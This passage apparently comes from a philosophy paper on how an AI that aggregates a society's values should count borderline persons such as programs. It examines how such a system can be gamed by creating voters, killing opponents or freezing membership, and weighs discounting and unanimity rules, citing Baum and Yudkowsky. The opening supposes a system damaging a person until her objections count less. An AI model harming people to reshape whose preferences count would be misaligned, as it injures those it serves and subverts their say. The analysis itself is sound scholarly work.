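The gap theorist's version avoids this, but it would let the system build 100 borderline workers for the price of ten persons and ignore everything the workers wanted. The system could also discount an existing person's objections by damaging her until she became a borderline case.

Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, discusses how people could exploit AI systems that follow a society's aggregate values. Someone who wants an AI to adopt his ethical views could kill everybody who holds different ones. If the AI follows the values of everyone currently alive, his views will then count as society's. Baum warns that such a system may even reward the killing, and also mentions fertility policy as a way to change who belongs to a society.

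Creating borderline members would be far easier than either. In the vote about power cuts, B led by half a vote once the programs' fractional votes were counted. A supporter of A could reverse this by making two programs that preferred A and were each persons to degree 0.4, which would give A 51.8 votes to B's 51.5.

### Freezing the membership

The simplest defence is to fix a date and count only the beings who are members then, so that creating more of them afterwards would not change the count. Yudkowsky's base of living humans initially works this way.

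If membership is frozen on a set date, somebody still has to decide about the beings who are borderline then, and the decision would be hard to reverse. People who knew the date in advance would have a reason to create allies or kill opponents before it. A freeze also preserves the effects of earlier crimes. Baum points out that the genocide of Indigenous peoples has left their values underrepresented, so an AI that adds up the values of the living may be biased against them.

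The freeze most disadvantages those who come later, including clear persons. A child born the day after it would never count. Baum notes that future generations could vastly outnumber the present one, and that people tend to care less about them than about themselves.

Yudkowsky answers that the members can vote to admit others, and Bostrom suggests building in a way to expand the base. But members who can change the rules can also shrink the group. Yudkowsky accepts that 80 per cent of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He doesn't want the programmers to rule this out in advance, because that would impose their own judgement on everybody else. He would allow them only to switch the system off.

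### Discounting

Giving borderline beings a fraction of a vote gives them some say without treating them as full members. But the fractions depend on how we weigh the sharpenings, and 100 borderline beings may outvote ten persons. If status doesn't come in amounts, a fraction is also wrong on every sharpening.

One could remove the reward for creating either the ten persons or the 100 borderline beings by giving the system no credit for satisfying preferences that exist only because it created them. But if the system ignored those preferences altogether, it could create persons and neglect them. If it had to respect those preferences once they existed, anyone could still swing a vote by creating more voters.

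Another solution is to make creators share their vote with whatever they create. This would stop a company from gaining influence by running a million programs. However, the same rule would give a mother of four a fifth of a vote. An exception for children is easy to defend while the programs are clearly not persons, but it becomes harder to defend as the programs come closer to being persons.

### Requiring agreement

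A third rule lets the system depart from the present arrangement only if the change is an improvement on every sharpening. This removes the incentive to create borderline beings instead of persons. Creating ten definite persons adds 10 on every sharpening, but creating 100 borderline beings adds nothing on the sharpenings that exclude them.

In the vote about power cuts, neither A nor B wins on every sharpening, so the current schedule would stay in place. That favours whoever benefits from it, and it may be the result of an earlier vote that left the programs out.

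The rule also lets an opponent block a change with few resources. Suppose 80 clear persons want a new schedule and 20 don't. An opponent could create 60 programs that were borderline persons and preferred the old schedule. On the sharpenings that counted all 60 as persons, the vote would be tied at 80 each, so the old schedule would stay. At 1 unit per program, overruling the four-to-one majority would take 60 units.

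Yudkowsky's original proposal has a similar asymmetry. The AI needs more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it, and when people's wishes are too unpredictable, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer instead of guessing. Later in the paper, he doubted whether such rules belonged in the starting design, because they could make it too hard for humanity to replace that design with a better one.

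Waiting also requires an existing arrangement to keep. If the city has never had power cuts and must start them tonight, the system has to choose A or B even though the sharpenings disagree. It would need a further rule for indeterminate choices, such as Randomize or mind-making, or a decision from someone with the authority to make it.
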